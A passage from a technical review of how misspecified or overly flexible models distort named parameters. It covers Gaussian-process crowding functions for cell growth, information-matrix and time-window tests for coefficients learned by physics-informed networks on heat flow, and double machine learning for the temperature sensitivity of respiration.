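Their alternative keeps r and K but replaces the formula for f with an unknown function that has a Gaussian process prior. The prior's mean is the logistic form, 1 − û. The function can't be negative, and it is fixed at 1 at zero density and at 0 at capacity.

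If the value of f at zero were not fixed, an analyst could double r, halve f and get the same curve. The condition on the slope of the friction term prevents the same kind of ambiguity in the simple machine.

Browning and colleagues compared four models on data from two starting densities, 10% and 50% of capacity. They used the logistic model, the true model with β fixed at 2, Richards' model with β estimated, and the flexible model. The logistic model's posteriors for r at the two starting densities excluded the true value and did not overlap. The other three models' posteriors contained the true value at both densities. The true model gave the narrowest posteriors, and the flexible model gave the widest at the 10% start.

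When the data start at 50% of capacity, the flexible model's posterior for r covers several orders of magnitude. The cells grow at 0.75 per day at half capacity, which determines only the product r · f(0.5). The prior puts f(0.5) at 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2, so values from 0.1 to 0.9 are plausible, and on that evidence r could be anywhere from 0.83 to 7.5 per day. The estimate is this uncertain because nobody observed the cells at low density. The logistic model gives a precise estimate from the same data only because its formula extends the curve down to zero density.

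### Averages over an uneven dish

Richards' model included the true growth law in the previous experiment, but Browning and colleagues next simulated a case where neither it nor the logistic model does. In a scratch assay, researchers scrape a strip of cells from a layer and watch the rest spread into the gap. The simulated cells moved by diffusion and grew logistically at every point, again with r = 1 per day. Two dishes started with the same average density, but the scratch covered 40% of one and 20% of the other. The analyst sees only the average density over time.

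An average of logistic growth is not logistic. Let ū be the average density. Movement within the dish doesn't change it, so averaging the growth term over the dish gives

dū/dt = r · ū(1 − ū/K) − (r/K) · (variance of u across the dish).

The logistic model omits the last term, so the estimate of r falls to compensate. A wider scratch makes the density more uneven, which lowers the estimate further. The table gives the estimates, with 95% intervals in brackets.

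| Model and scratch | 5 observations per time point | 200 observations per time point |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic, wide | 0.673 (0.648–0.699) | 0.693 (0.689–0.697) |
| Logistic, narrow | 0.895 (0.868–0.920) | 0.913 (0.909–0.918) |
| Flexible, wide | 0.927 (0.772–1.119) | 0.998 (0.909–1.054) |
| Flexible, narrow | 0.878 (0.750–1.165) | 1.042 (0.952–1.112) |

With 40 times the data, the logistic intervals shrink by a factor of nearly 6, to a width of about 1% of the estimate, and all of them exclude 1. The flexible intervals shrink by a factor of only about 2.5, to about 15% of the estimate, and all of them contain 1. Browning and colleagues attribute the remaining width to the missing spatial information, since average densities cannot show how the cells are arranged, however many are measured.

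The flexible model does not always give a better point estimate. For the narrow scratch with five observations, its best estimate is 0.878, slightly further from 1 than the logistic model's 0.895. Its advantage there is an interval that reflects how little information the data contain.

The crowding function also loses its meaning in this experiment. Every simulated cell responds to crowding in the same way, but the fitted f differs between the two scratches because it has absorbed the variance term. Browning and colleagues therefore call it an "effective" crowding function. The growth rate keeps its meaning because crowding and unevenness both matter less as the density approaches zero, where the model defines r. An analyst who used the fitted f to describe how cells respond to their neighbours would repeat the original mistake with a different part of the model.

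Browning and colleagues also fitted the full spatial model, assuming that the analyst knows where the scratch is, and the posterior for r became much narrower. They regard the simpler flexible model as more realistic, since an analyst with only average densities would rarely know the spatial arrangement.

### A diffusion rate that changes

Their last experiment concerns a parameter that varies over time. Cells often need a few days to recover from being placed in a dish. In the simulation, their diffusivity, the rate at which they spread, starts at about 10% of its final value and rises over ten days. The analyst measures the average density and the position of the advancing front, and wants to estimate both r and the final diffusivity.

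A model with constant diffusivity D fits these data almost as well as one that lets D change, but its posteriors for D and the growth rate r both miss the true values. The error in D affects the estimate of r because growth and diffusion together drive the front. In the standard version of this equation, a front settles to a speed of 2√(rD), so a change in r can offset an error in D.

When Browning and colleagues modelled the diffusivity as a flexible function of time, fixed to equal D at the end of the experiment, the posteriors contained both true values. The posterior for r was about as wide as under the wrong model, so the correction barely reduced precision. When they also treated the crowding function as unknown, the estimates became less certain.

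### What the flexible function assumes

The prior suits the first experiment unusually well. The true crowding function exceeds the prior mean by û(1 − û), and the prior's standard deviation is 0.8û(1 − û), so the truth lies exactly 1.25 standard deviations from the mean at every density. Had the true exponent been 4, the gap would have reached 3.75 standard deviations near capacity, and with a small data set the prior would have pulled the estimate of f further towards the logistic form. The prior also favours functions that change gradually over about half the range of densities, so it would smooth out a sudden onset of crowding. It rules out negative values of f, which would be needed to describe a population that shrinks when it is too sparse. Browning and colleagues chose these settings for demonstration and say that past experiments could supply better ones.

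The analyst must also know which term is wrong, because making one term flexible doesn't stop an error in another from affecting it. *Simultaneous inference of environmental and interaction forces in collective dynamics* (2026) tests a method on simulated groups of moving particles that learns the force between particles as a flexible function but uses a fixed formula for the force from the environment. When that formula was wrong, the learned force was only "marginally accurate".

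A correction can leave a named parameter close to its true value even without a condition like f(0) = 1. *Bayesian Nonparametric Mixed-Effect ODEs with Gaussian Processes* (2026) added flexible corrections to a wrong equation for an oscillator and estimated a parameter at about 0.774, close to its true value of 0.8. That result holds for one set of fixed settings, so it is weak evidence that the data alone separate the parameter from the correction. In *Semiparametric Growth-Curve Modeling in Hierarchical, Longitudinal Studies* (2025), a flexible logistic curve fitted to data on Greek tractors departs clearly from the logistic form, and the paper concludes that the curve's parameters no longer have their "traditional meaning", even though the estimated rate barely changed.

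### Whether to simplify

Fixing β at 1 makes r identifiable by assuming that crowding is logistic, which the data do not establish. The resulting narrow interval measures uncertainty about r under that assumption and leaves out uncertainty about the form of crowding. Browning and colleagues conclude that analysts should aim to describe a parameter's uncertainty accurately before they try to estimate it precisely.

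Such assumptions can change conclusions from real data. In the coral study, the time scale of regrowth estimated with one growth model was 625 days when the analysts also estimated the initial density, and 1,429 days under the more standard practice of ignoring its variability.

But a more flexible model can give worse estimates than a simpler one. *On Model Expansion, Model Contraction, Identifiability and Prior Information* (Gustafson, 2005) studies estimating the share of a population exposed to a risk from two imperfect tests. The model assumes that the tests err independently, and it becomes identifiable if the analyst splits the population into two groups with different exposure. Gustafson found that wrongly assuming independence usually did less damage than using two groups that were nearly alike, which leaves even a correct model almost unidentifiable. With 2,000 people and a true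 share of 30%, the typical error was about 12 percentage points when the groups' exposure differed by 10 points, and about half that when it differed by 20. A simplification can therefore be worthwhile if its bias is small compared with the uncertainty it removes, though an analyst rarely knows the size of the bias in advance.

Browning and Simpson (2023), in *Geometric analysis enables biological insight from complex non-identifiable models using simple surrogates*, work out how the identifiable parameters of a simple model relate to the unidentifiable parameters of a more complex model of tumour growth. They can then use a precise estimate from the simple model to narrow down the parameter combinations possible in the complex one, instead of interpreting the simple model's parameters literally.

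A new experiment can sometimes avoid the choice. *Optimal experiment design for practical parameter identifiability and model discrimination* (Liu, Maini and Baker, 2025) adds a death rate to the logistic model. In this model, cells that divide at 0.45 per hour and die at 0.15 per hour, with K at 3,900 cells per square millimetre, follow exactly the same growth curve as cells that divide at 0.3 per hour and never die, with K at 2,600. An analyst who dropped the death rate could report a precise division rate of 0.3 per hour, a third too low for the first population.

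Liu and colleagues instead simulated an intervention that lowers K for part of the experiment, for example by restricting nutrients. A reduction of 200 cells per square millimetre for 10 of the 25 hours made all three parameters identifiable, while a reduction of 50 was too weak. Adding a toxin that raises the death rate would not help, because the two populations would still follow identical curves. These calculations assume that growth is logistic apart from the deaths, so an experiment designed this way could still give a precise estimate of the wrong rate if crowding takes another form.

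## The diffusion rate of a heated bar: testing a coefficient after training

Browning and colleagues could measure the errors in their growth rates because they had simulated the cells. An analyst with real measurements has only the fitted model, the conditions of the experiment and the residuals (the gaps between the data and the model's predictions). *Wrong Operator or Blind Design?* (Fock, 2026) proposes three tests that use only this information to check a coefficient that a neural network has learned. On simulated heat flow in a bar, the tests detect most of the wrong equations, but each misses some.

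### Physics-informed neural networks

The temperature u of a bar at position x and time t follows the heat equation,

∂u/∂t = α · ∂²u/∂x².

The named parameter α is the diffusion rate, and heat spreads faster when it is larger. The traditional way to estimate α is to solve the equation for many trial values and keep the value whose solution best fits the data. A physics-informed neural network instead learns α and the solution together. *Physics Informed Deep Learning (Part II)* (Raissi, Perdikaris and Karniadakis, 2017) describes the procedure, which has four steps for the heat equation.

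1. A network takes a position and a time and outputs a temperature u(x, t).
2. Automatic differentiation, a technique for computing exact derivatives of a program's output, gives the derivatives of u with respect to x and t.
3. Putting these derivatives into the equation gives f = ∂u/∂t − α · ∂²u/∂x², which is zero wherever the network satisfies the equation.
4. Training adjusts the network's weights and α together to minimise the average of (u(xᵢ, tᵢ) − yᵢ)² over the measurements yᵢ, plus the average of f² over a set of chosen points.

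The coefficient appears only in the second average, so the data influence it indirectly, through the shape of the solution that the network learns.

The method can be accurate when the equation is right. Raissi and colleagues tried it on Burgers' equation, a simplified model of fluid flow with two coefficients. With 2,000 noise-free measurements, the errors in the coefficients were 0.10% and 0.47%. With 10% noise they were 0.10% and 6.4%.

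A low training loss shows only that the network roughly satisfies the equation in the loss. McShannon and Dietrich (2026) show this for user-supplied coefficients in *Parameter misspecification in physics-informed neural networks*. They trained networks on the flow in a box with a moving lid and gave some of them a viscosity one third too low. Early in training, these networks had a lower loss (0.0063) than those with the correct viscosity (0.0075).

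McShannon and Dietrich can recover the coefficient ν that a network was trained on by writing the equation's residual as A − νB and computing ν = AᵀB / BᵀB. This detects a coefficient that differs from its documented value, but it cannot show whether the equation describes the real fluid.

### One rate fitted to three

In Fock's simulation, the bar has length 1 and both ends stay at zero temperature. The temperature is a sum of three sine-shaped patterns:

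u(x, t) = Σ cₙ · sin(nπx) · exp(−αₙn²π²t), for n = 1, 3 and 5.

The amplitudes cₙ are 1, 0.3 and 0.1, and the rates αₙ are 0.010, 0.005 and 0.020. Real data could take this form if heat reached one sensor by several paths. The fitted model has a single rate α, so it leaves out the differences between the three rates.

The estimate of α from measurements between times 0 and 1 is about 0.0070. Fock counts this as a 30% error relative to a nominal value of 0.010, the rate of the largest pattern. The three patterns don't share a single rate, so the size of the error depends on the choice of nominal value, but 0.0070 is not the rate of any of them.

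The value can be worked out by hand. At the best α, the derivative of the average squared error is zero. This derivative is proportional to a sum with one term for each pattern,

cₙ²n²π² · ∫ t · [exp(−(αₙ + α)n²π²t) − exp(−2αn²π²t)] dt,

with the integral running from 0 to 1. A term is zero if α equals that pattern's own rate, positive if α is too high for the pattern and negative if α is too low. At α = 0.00703 the terms are −0.086, +0.207 and −0.121, which cancel. The slow third pattern pulls the estimate down, and the other two pull it up. Although the third pattern starts at less than a third of the first one's amplitude, it has more influence because it fades nine times as fast for a given rate, so a change in α affects it more.

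This 0.00703 is the pseudo-true value, the limit that White's theory predicts for a misspecified model. Adding parameters to the estimator does not change it. Fock obtained 0.007028 by fitting α directly and 0.007030 with networks of 49 and 241 parameters trained on the same squared error. Those networks output only the rate, so we can infer little from them about other kinds of flexibility. A model that let the rate vary along the bar was further off, by 42%. A physics-informed network with 8,578 parameters gave 0.00694. Its limit is slightly different because its loss also includes the heat equation, the temperatures at the ends and the initial temperatures.

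### Why the usual checks miss the error

The one-rate model's typical prediction error is 0.027. This is 1.36 times the noise when the noise has a standard deviation of 0.02 (about 3% of the typical temperature), 0.55 times when it is 0.05, and 0.14 times when it is 0.2. The coefficient is 30% or 31% too low at every noise level.

Fock measures the prediction error against the noise-free temperatures, which an analyst never sees. The variance of the residuals is the sum of the variances of the noise and the model's error. It is 30% higher than the variance of the noise alone at a noise level of 0.05, but only 1.9% higher at 0.2. An analyst who knows the noise level accurately could notice the 30% difference, but one who estimates the noise from the residuals would count the model's error as noise.

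*Sequential Structure-Sensitive Residual Diagnostics for PDE Inverse Problems* (Kazlauskaite, 2026) finds the same weakness in models of diffusion, slow fluid flow and glacier ice. The physics in these problems tends to smooth out the effect of a model's error, so the residuals are small but follow a pattern. Wrong models that gave materially wrong results passed checks on the size of the residuals but failed tests for patterns. Kazlauskaite's method compares the residuals with 13 spatial patterns at a range of sizes and updates the evidence after each measurement. It rejects the model when the evidence for a pattern reaches 20 to 1, which keeps the chance of a false alarm to at most 5% however often the analyst checks the evidence.

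Cross-validation does not solve the problem either. It fits a model to part of the data and measures the prediction error on the rest. If the analyst divides the data at random, every part covers the same times and positions, so every fit approaches the same pseudo-true value. A rate of 0.0070 would even have a lower error on the held-out data than 0.010, since 0.0070 minimises the squared error under those conditions. A three-rate model would probably have a lower error still if the analyst included one. But cross-validation only ranks candidates, as Fock points out, so it selects one even when all of them are wrong.

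### The information-matrix test

White's test compares two measures of information, one from the curvature of the log-likelihood and one from its squared slope, which should agree when the model is right. Fock computes both with respect to α. For each measurement, let r be the residual, χ the sensitivity ∂u/∂α of the predicted temperature, and u″ the second derivative of that prediction with respect to α. With σ̂² as the variance of the residuals,

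- the slope is s = rχ / σ̂²,
- the curvature is h = (−χ² + ru″) / σ̂²,
- their combination is d = h + s².

The test statistic is I = N · d̄² / V, where N is the number of measurements, d̄ is the average of d and V is its variance. Rearranging the definition shows what the test detects:

d = χ²(r² − σ̂²) / σ̂⁴ + ru″ / σ̂².

The first term is positive on average if the residuals are larger where the prediction is more sensitive to α. Random noise of constant size doesn't tend to produce this pattern, but a wrong equation can. In the bar, the model starts from the known initial temperatures, so its error and the effect of α are both zero at first and then grow with time. The analyst doesn't need to know the noise level, because the test measures where the residuals are large and estimates their overall size from the data.

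To set the threshold, Fock simulates 2,000 data sets from the fitted model and finds the value of I that 5% of them exceed. The table gives results from 30 repeats with a one-rate model and 1,920 measurements at a noise level of 0.02.

| Rates in the data | Median I, direct fit | Threshold | Rejections | Median I, physics-informed network | Rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.193 | 2.41 | 1 of 30 | 0.220 | 2 of 30 |
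| Three | 223.9 | 2.66 | 30 of 30 | 130.6 | 30 of 30 |
| Four | 85.0 | 2.59 | 30 of 30 | 39.3 | 30 of 30 |

The test can also reject a neural network because training stopped before reaching the best fit. Fock trained a network with the right structure, using a separate temperature field and rate for each of the three patterns. The test still rejected it in 30 of 200 runs, and the network underestimated the fastest rate by about 13%. A model that used the exact sine patterns and learned only the rates was rejected in 4 of the same 200 runs. If the test rejects a network but not a direct fit of the same equation, the fault is probably in the training.

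The test also applies outside physics. *Detection of Cognitive Diagnostic Model Misspecification using New Lancaster-Chesher Information Matrix Tests* (Golden and Hosseinpourkhoshkbari, 2026) adapts it to models that use exam answers to infer which skills a student has mastered. If such a model leaves out a skill, the remaining skills can change meaning. The paper deletes skills from a model of fraction problems and reports that its tests detected misspecification well in simulations.

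### Whether the data could reveal a richer model

A test may fail to reject a wrong model because the error has too little effect on the measurements. If the fifth pattern has almost no amplitude, its rate hardly affects the temperature, and the data cannot show whether that rate differs from the others. Fock's second test checks for this. The analyst specifies a richer model, here one with a separate rate for each pattern, and calculates how precisely the existing measurements could determine the extra rates, without having to fit the richer model.

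The calculation uses an information matrix R. Its entry for two rates is the sum, over all measurements, of the product of the temperature's sensitivities to those rates, divided by the noise variance. The test statistic for the fifth pattern's rate is

T = α² · (R₅₅ − R₅ᵣ · Rᵣᵣ⁻¹ · Rᵣ₅),

where r stands for the other two rates and α is the fitted single rate. The subtraction removes information that cannot be separated from the effects of those other rates. T is the square of the rate divided by its expected standard error. At T = 2159 the expected standard error is 2.2% of the rate, and below T = 1 it is larger than the rate itself. Fock treats a value below 1 as a sign that the experiment needs to change.

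| Process that generated the data | Amplitude of fifth pattern | Rejections by the first test | T |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rate | 0.1 | 1 of 30 | 2159 |
| One rate | 0.001 | 2 of 30 | 0.216 |
| Three rates | 0.1 | 30 of 30 | 2378 |
| Different rate in fifth pattern only | 0.001 | 2 of 30 | 0.216 |
| Different rates in first and third patterns, fifth absent | 0 | 19 of 30 | 0 |

The one-rate model is wrong in the fourth row, but the first test rejects it no more often than it rejects a correct model. The analyst can tell from the low value of T that this result gives no information about the fifth pattern. T is proportional to the square of the amplitude, so reducing the amplitude by a factor of 100 reduces T by a factor of 10,000.

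Measurements in the wrong places can cause the same problem. In an example from *HYCO* (2026), sensors cover only part of the region where a wave equation holds. A physics-informed network and a conventional solver both fit the measurements well but get the coefficients wrong.

Fock's second test also has a weakness, because it uses the fitted rate instead of the true one. If measurements start after about time 1.25, the fifth pattern has faded too far for the data to determine its rate. But at the fitted rate of roughly 0.007, the model predicts that much of the pattern remains, and T stays above 286, so the test wrongly indicates that the data are adequate.

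### Refitting on separate time windows

O'Hagan's heated object and Browning's cells gave different estimates under different conditions because the models were wrong. Fock uses this effect as a third test. The analyst divides the measurements into several time windows, fits α separately in each and computes

Q = Σ (α̂ₖ − ᾱ)² / SEₖ²,

where α̂ₖ is the estimate from window k, SEₖ is its standard error and ᾱ is the weighted average of the estimates. A large Q means that the estimates differ by more than noise would explain.

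If all the patterns share one rate, every term in the derivative given earlier is zero at that rate, whichever times the integral covers, so estimates from different time windows should differ only because of noise. With three rates, the pseudo-true value falls from 0.00931 in the first quarter of the experiment to 0.00664 in the last, a change of 27% of the nominal rate. The fast fifth pattern raises the estimate most at the start and has faded by the end. Q rejected the one-rate model in all 30 repeats. It also rejected a correct model in 4 of 30 repeats, and in 11 of 200 when Fock extended the experiment.

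The drift also appears in physics-informed networks, whose estimates fell from 0.00902 to 0.00651. False alarms are more common with these networks, at 35 of 200, because training may stop at a different distance from the best fit in each window. A direct fit on the same windows helps to tell whether a drift comes from an error in the model or from incomplete training. A drift could also mean that the coefficient really changes over time, in which case the one-rate model would still be wrong but would need a different correction.

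### Comparing the remedies

When a test shows the equation is wrong, the analyst can change its structure or add a learned discrepancy term. Fock compared the two at a noise level of 0.02. A model with one rate per pattern had an error of 1.4% in the coefficient. A physics-informed network that kept the single rate and learned a correction to the equation had an error of 16.5%, about half the error without a correction. At noise levels of 0.1 and above, the corrected network did worse than the uncorrected one.

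As with the simple machine, a correction may still help prediction. *Latent representation learning based model correction and uncertainty quantification for PDEs* (2026) reports experiments in which a correction network brought the predictions of a wrong equation close to those of the right one. Fock's comparison also favours the structural remedy, because Fock knew which structure had generated the data. The tests can show that a single rate is inadequate without showing what should replace it.

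### Where the tests fail

The information-matrix test can fail to detect a wrong equation. Fock simulated a bar that also loses heat everywhere in proportion to its temperature, which adds a reaction term −hu to the equation, and fitted a model without that term. The test rejected the model in 93% of repeats at h = 0.16, 7% at h = 0.18, 37% at h = 0.20, and all repeats from h = 0.23 upward. Near h = 0.18, the average of d happens to be close to zero even though the equation is wrong. Fock cannot yet explain why this occurs at that value.

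At h = 0.18, the fitted diffusion rate α is 0.0189, almost twice the true 0.010, because it has absorbed the effect of the heat loss. Refitting by quarters exposes the problem, since the estimate rises from 0.0138 to 0.0229. Q rejects the model every time, as do simpler tests for patterns in the residuals.

Noise can make the tests too lenient or too strict. The information-matrix test detected the three-rate data in every repeat up to a noise level of 0.05, but in only 30% of repeats at 0.1 and 10% at 0.2, even though the coefficient was still about 30% too low. Correlated noise, where each error partly carries over to the next moment, made the test too strict. It rejected a correct model in 6 of 30 repeats under moderate correlation and 11 of 30 under strong correlation. Simulating the noise in blocks, which preserves the correlation, reduced these false rejections to 3 or fewer and kept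 the test's power. A rejection may therefore result from a wrong assumption about the noise.

Refitting on windows cannot detect a missing pattern that doesn't overlap the fitted patterns at the measurement points, because such a pattern leaves every window's estimate unchanged. The information-matrix test can detect such a pattern, but only while it lasts. When Fock fitted three rates to data with four, the test rejected the model in 97% of repeats in the first quarter and almost never afterwards, because the missing pattern had faded.

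Passing all three tests does not establish that the equation is right, because each result depends on when and where the measurements were taken, how noisy they were, and which richer model the analyst thought of. All of Fock's evidence also comes from one equation with a known solution.

### Errors when the equation is right

A network can learn a wrong coefficient even when its equation has the right form. In *Beyond Field Accuracy*, Zhang and Tao (2026) trained networks on simulated data from three equations, giving each network the correct form of the equation. Each data set had 200 measurements, with noise equal to 30% of the spread in the true values. Across 24 networks, the correlation between the accuracy of the learned solution and the accuracy of the coefficient was only 0.06.

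Zhang and Tao diagnose such errors in two ways. First, they measure how well the data could determine the coefficient without a network, by repeatedly generating noisy data and estimating the coefficient with a conventional solver for the same equation. The average error was 2.3% for the Allen–Cahn equation, which describes how materials separate, 6.7% for the Buckley–Leverett equation, which describes how two fluids move through rock, and 17.5% for Burgers' equation.

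The second axis concerns the solution that the network has learned. They freeze the network and calculate which coefficient would best satisfy the equation, given that solution. Let r be the equation's residuals at the true coefficient, J their sensitivity to the logarithm of the coefficient, and M a matrix of weights. The displacement from the true value, on a logarithmic scale, is approximately

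D = −B / H, with B = JᵀMr and H = JᵀMJ.

D depends on whether the residuals resemble the effect of changing the coefficient. Small residuals that do can shift the estimate a long way, while large residuals with a different shape may barely affect it. This is also absorption, but here the coefficient makes up for errors in the learned solution instead of a missing process. In 240 newly trained networks, D gave the correct sign of the coefficient's error in 237, and its correlation with the signed error was 0.994.

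Together the two measurements suggest what to try next.

| Precision the data allow | Small displacement D | Large displacement D |
|---|---|---|
| High | Check the training and the form of the equation | Change how training weighs the equation's residuals |
| Low | Collect better data or estimate fewer quantities | Improve both the data and the use of the residuals |

On the Allen–Cahn data, the networks had an average error of 9.8%, compared with 2.4% for the conventional solver, so most of the room for improvement was in the network. On Burgers' equation, the network had a lower error than the solver (13.8% compared with 17.3%), and the main limitation was the data.

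The formula for D requires the true coefficient, so analysts can use it to diagnose a method on simulated problems but not to measure the error in a real estimate. With real data, they can calculate D around the reported value, which shows whether that value is stable but not how far it is from the truth. The first axis depends on an accurate solver. A coarser solver biased Zhang and Tao's coefficients for Burgers' equation and the Buckley–Leverett equation by about 10% even without noise, and the nominal 95% intervals for the Buckley–Leverett equation contained the true value only 72.5% of the time.

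## The temperature sensitivity of respiration: a neural network that can cancel the parameter

The physics-informed networks of the previous section learn the solution of an equation written out in full. In a grey-box, or hybrid, model, theory supplies part of the equation and a neural network supplies the rest. Researchers fit the theory's parameters and the network's weights together. The network should account for whatever the theory leaves out, so that the omission doesn't distort the values of the named parameters. But a flexible enough network can also reproduce the effect of a named parameter, and then the data no longer determine that parameter's value.

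### One respiration curve, many sensitivities

Ecosystem respiration is the carbon dioxide that all the organisms in a place give off. Ecologists often model it as

R = R_b · Q10^((T − 15)/10),

where T is the air temperature in degrees Celsius. R_b is the base respiration, the rate at 15 degrees, which varies with the season and other conditions. The named parameter Q10 is the temperature sensitivity, the factor by which respiration grows when the temperature rises by 10 degrees and nothing else changes. A Q10 of 1.5 means a 50% increase.

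Nobody has a reliable formula for the base respiration, so a grey-box model uses a neural network for it. The analyst must decide whether temperature should be one of the network's inputs. Including it seems cautious, since temperature may have effects that the exponential term misses. Cohrs, Varando and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Hybrid Modeling with Double Machine Learning*, show the consequence. For any positive number c,

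R_b · Q10^((T − 15)/10) = [R_b · c^((T − 15)/10)] · (Q10/c)^((T − 15)/10).

A network that takes temperature as an input can learn the whole expression in square brackets, and the fitted sensitivity is then Q10/c. If the true Q10 is 1.5, the true base respiration is 1 unit at every temperature, and c is 1.2, the fitted sensitivity is 1.5/1.2 = 1.25.

| Temperature | True base | True factor, 1.5^((T − 15)/10) | Learned base | Fitted factor, 1.25^((T − 15)/10) | Respiration in both models |
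|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 °C | 1 | 0.667 | 0.833 | 0.800 | 0.667 |
| 15 °C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 25 °C | 1 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.25 | 1.5 |
| 35 °C | 1 | 2.25 | 1.44 | 1.563 | 2.25 |

With c = 1.5, the fitted sensitivity is 1, which would mean temperature has no effect. With c = 3, it is 0.5, so warming would appear to halve respiration. The predictions are the same for every c, including at temperatures the analyst held back for testing. *Scientifically-Interpretable Reasoning Network (ScIReN)* (2025) describes the same compensation in its experiments, where the learned base respiration "soaked up" temperature effects that belonged in the Q10 term.

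This problem differs from misspecification. The logistic growth model was too rigid to represent the real process, so its growth rate converged on one wrong value. The grey-box respiration model can represent the real process, with a Q10 of 1.5 and the right base respiration, but many other settings fit equally well, which is called equifinality. It therefore has to be constrained, rather than given the extra freedom a misspecified model needs. The discrepancy term added to the simple machine likewise allowed many values of its efficiency to fit equally well.

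Equifinality also arises when a model divides a measured total into parts. *Non-Interfering Asymmetric AdamW Updates for Constrained Exploration of Equifinality in Hybrid Models* (2026) describes a grey-box model of the water and carbon cycles in which evaporation comes from plants, soil and rain caught on leaves. Researchers train the model on total evaporation, so different divisions can fit the data equally well.

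### Why prediction error cannot choose

Takeishi and Kalousis (2022), in *Deep Grey-Box Modeling With Adaptive Data-Driven Models Toward Trustworthy Estimation*, prove a general version of this result. In the simplest case, a prediction is the sum of a theory's output f_T(x; θ), with parameter θ, and a network's output f_D(x). They assume that the network, and the combined model at any value of θ, can approximate any continuous function as closely as one likes. They also assume that the outputs vary continuously with the inputs and parameters. Under these assumptions, for any fitted model and any other value θ′, some setting of the network's weights gives almost exactly the same training error with θ′.

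In the additive case, the argument takes one step. When θ changes to θ′, the network adds

f_T(x; θ) − f_T(x; θ′)

to its previous output. This difference is a continuous function, so the network can approximate it, and the sum of the two parts stays the same. In the respiration model the parts multiply, so the network compensates with a factor, c^((T − 15)/10), instead of a difference.

Real networks cannot approximate every function, but Takeishi and Kalousis note that the result holds approximately whenever the network is much more expressive than the theory. It doesn't apply if the theory's equation takes the network's output as an input and restricts what the whole model can predict. It also doesn't apply to a respiration model whose network receives no information about temperature. That network gives the same base respiration on a cold night and a warm one when other conditions are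 the same, so only Q10 can account for any difference in respiration between the two nights.

### Regularisers as hidden assumptions

Analysts usually choose among equally good fits by adding a regulariser, a penalty that training minimises along with the prediction error. Yin and colleagues' method APHYNITY, for example, penalises the size of the network's output. Takeishi (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Hybrid Model Learning for Architecture-Agnostic Parameter Estimation*, explains that when a model sums the outputs of the network and the theory, a smaller contribution from the network means a larger one from the theory.

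This preference for theory assumes something about the missing process, as the simple machine shows. A network added to the machine's model can make up the difference for any efficiency, as the discrepancy term could, and its contribution is smallest at the least-squares slope. For efforts between 0.1 and 4, the rule therefore selects 0.566 again instead of the true 0.65, and the fitted efficiency includes as much of the friction's effect as it did without a network. The rule would recover the true efficiency only if friction were uncorrelated with effort over that range, but the two are correlated.

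Other rules make other assumptions. Takeishi and Kalousis mention penalising any correlation between the outputs of the theory and the network. For the machine, that penalty is zero at an efficiency of 0.566 and also at an efficiency of zero, where the theory contributes nothing. *Hybrid Generative Modeling for Incomplete Physics* (Singh, Falkiewicz and Kalousis, 2025) uses optimal transport, which looks for the smallest change that turns the theory's simulations into realistic data. In the respiration model, if a rule kept the base respiration as constant as possible, the fitted Q10 would include the effect of every seasonal change that happens to follow temperature, just as the fertiliser coefficient included the effect of irrigation.

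Takeishi's experiments include a pendulum, which suits the smallest-network rule, and a spring, which doesn't. The pendulum's theory includes gravity but omits damping, which depends on velocity. Velocity is almost uncorrelated with the pull of gravity over a full swing, and the rule reduced the error in the pendulum's frequency from 0.020 to 0.0004. The spring's theory includes a force proportional to the displacement v, but omits damping and a force proportional to v³. The rule left an error of 0.187 in the spring's stiffness, compared with 0.013 for the best method. This is probably because v³ rises and falls with v, so a change in stiffness can make up for part of the missing force.

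Takeishi and Kalousis recommend studying a regulariser before interpreting its estimates. They give the network the theory's parameter as an additional input and train it over a plausible range of values, so that it learns to complement each of them. The analyst can then calculate the penalty at every value without retraining. If the penalty hardly changes along some parameter, the regulariser can't identify that parameter, and they suggest not interpreting it. Plotting the penalties of several regularisers together shows whether the estimate depends on which one is used. A sharp minimum does not show that the estimate is right, since the machine's penalty has a clear minimum at the wrong efficiency.

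### Double machine learning

Cohrs and colleagues replace the regulariser with explicit assumptions about causes. Their method, double machine learning, comes from econometrics, where researchers use it to estimate the effect of a treatment on an outcome. Here the treatment is temperature. Taking logarithms turns the respiration equation into a sum:

log R = log R_b + f · log Q10, with f = (T − 15)/10.

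The procedure has four steps.

1. Train a model to predict log R from the season and any other conditions, but not from temperature.
2. Train another model to predict f from the same conditions.
3. Subtract both predictions from the observed values, which leaves the respiration and temperature that those conditions don't explain.
4. Fit a line through zero to the leftover values of log R and f. Its slope estimates log Q10.

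The slope depends on whether a night that is warm for the time of year also has more respiration than usual for the time of year. The third step removes the seasonal pattern of summers being both warm and biologically active.

The method tolerates imperfect models in the first two steps. Let θ be the true log Q10, σ² the variance of temperature that the conditions cannot explain, and e_R and e_T the errors of the two trained models. With unlimited data the slope approaches

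[θσ² + average of (e_R · e_T)] / [σ² + average of e_T²].

The errors enter the bias only as products and squares, so halving both cuts the bias to about a quarter. In a direct fit, by contrast, a seasonal error in the base respiration shifts log Q10 in proportion to the error's size. The formula assumes that the errors are unrelated to the noise in the data used in the fourth step. Cohrs and colleagues therefore train the models and fit the line on different subsets, then swap the subsets so that they use all the data.

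Once Q10 is known, the analyst can divide the observed respiration by the temperature factor and train a network on the result. The network can safely use temperature as an input because Q10 is now fixed.

### Tests at Neustift

Cohrs and colleagues tested the method on respiration they simulated from air temperatures measured at a tower in Neustift, Austria, using a true Q10 of 1.5. The base respiration followed the yearly cycle of sunlight, smoothed over ten days, and random noise changed each value by about 20%. They drew 100 data sets at a range of sample sizes and compared double machine learning with end-to-end training, which fits Q10 and the network's weights together.

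When the network received temperature as an input, end-to-end training gave average Q10 estimates between 2.1 and 2.3 at every sample size. The estimates varied widely, and larger samples hardly reduced the variation. Training started from Q10 values drawn close to 1.5, so it moved away from the correct value. Any positive value was mathematically possible, but the starting value, the network's built-in tendencies and the first steps of training kept the estimates within a limited range. Cohrs and colleagues warn that an analyst could mistake this range for evidence about Q10.

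Without temperature as an input, both methods' estimates approached 1.5 as the sample size grew. Double machine learning needed fewer observations, and its estimates varied less. It had very little bias at any sample size when random forests, which average many decision trees, replaced neural networks in the first two steps.

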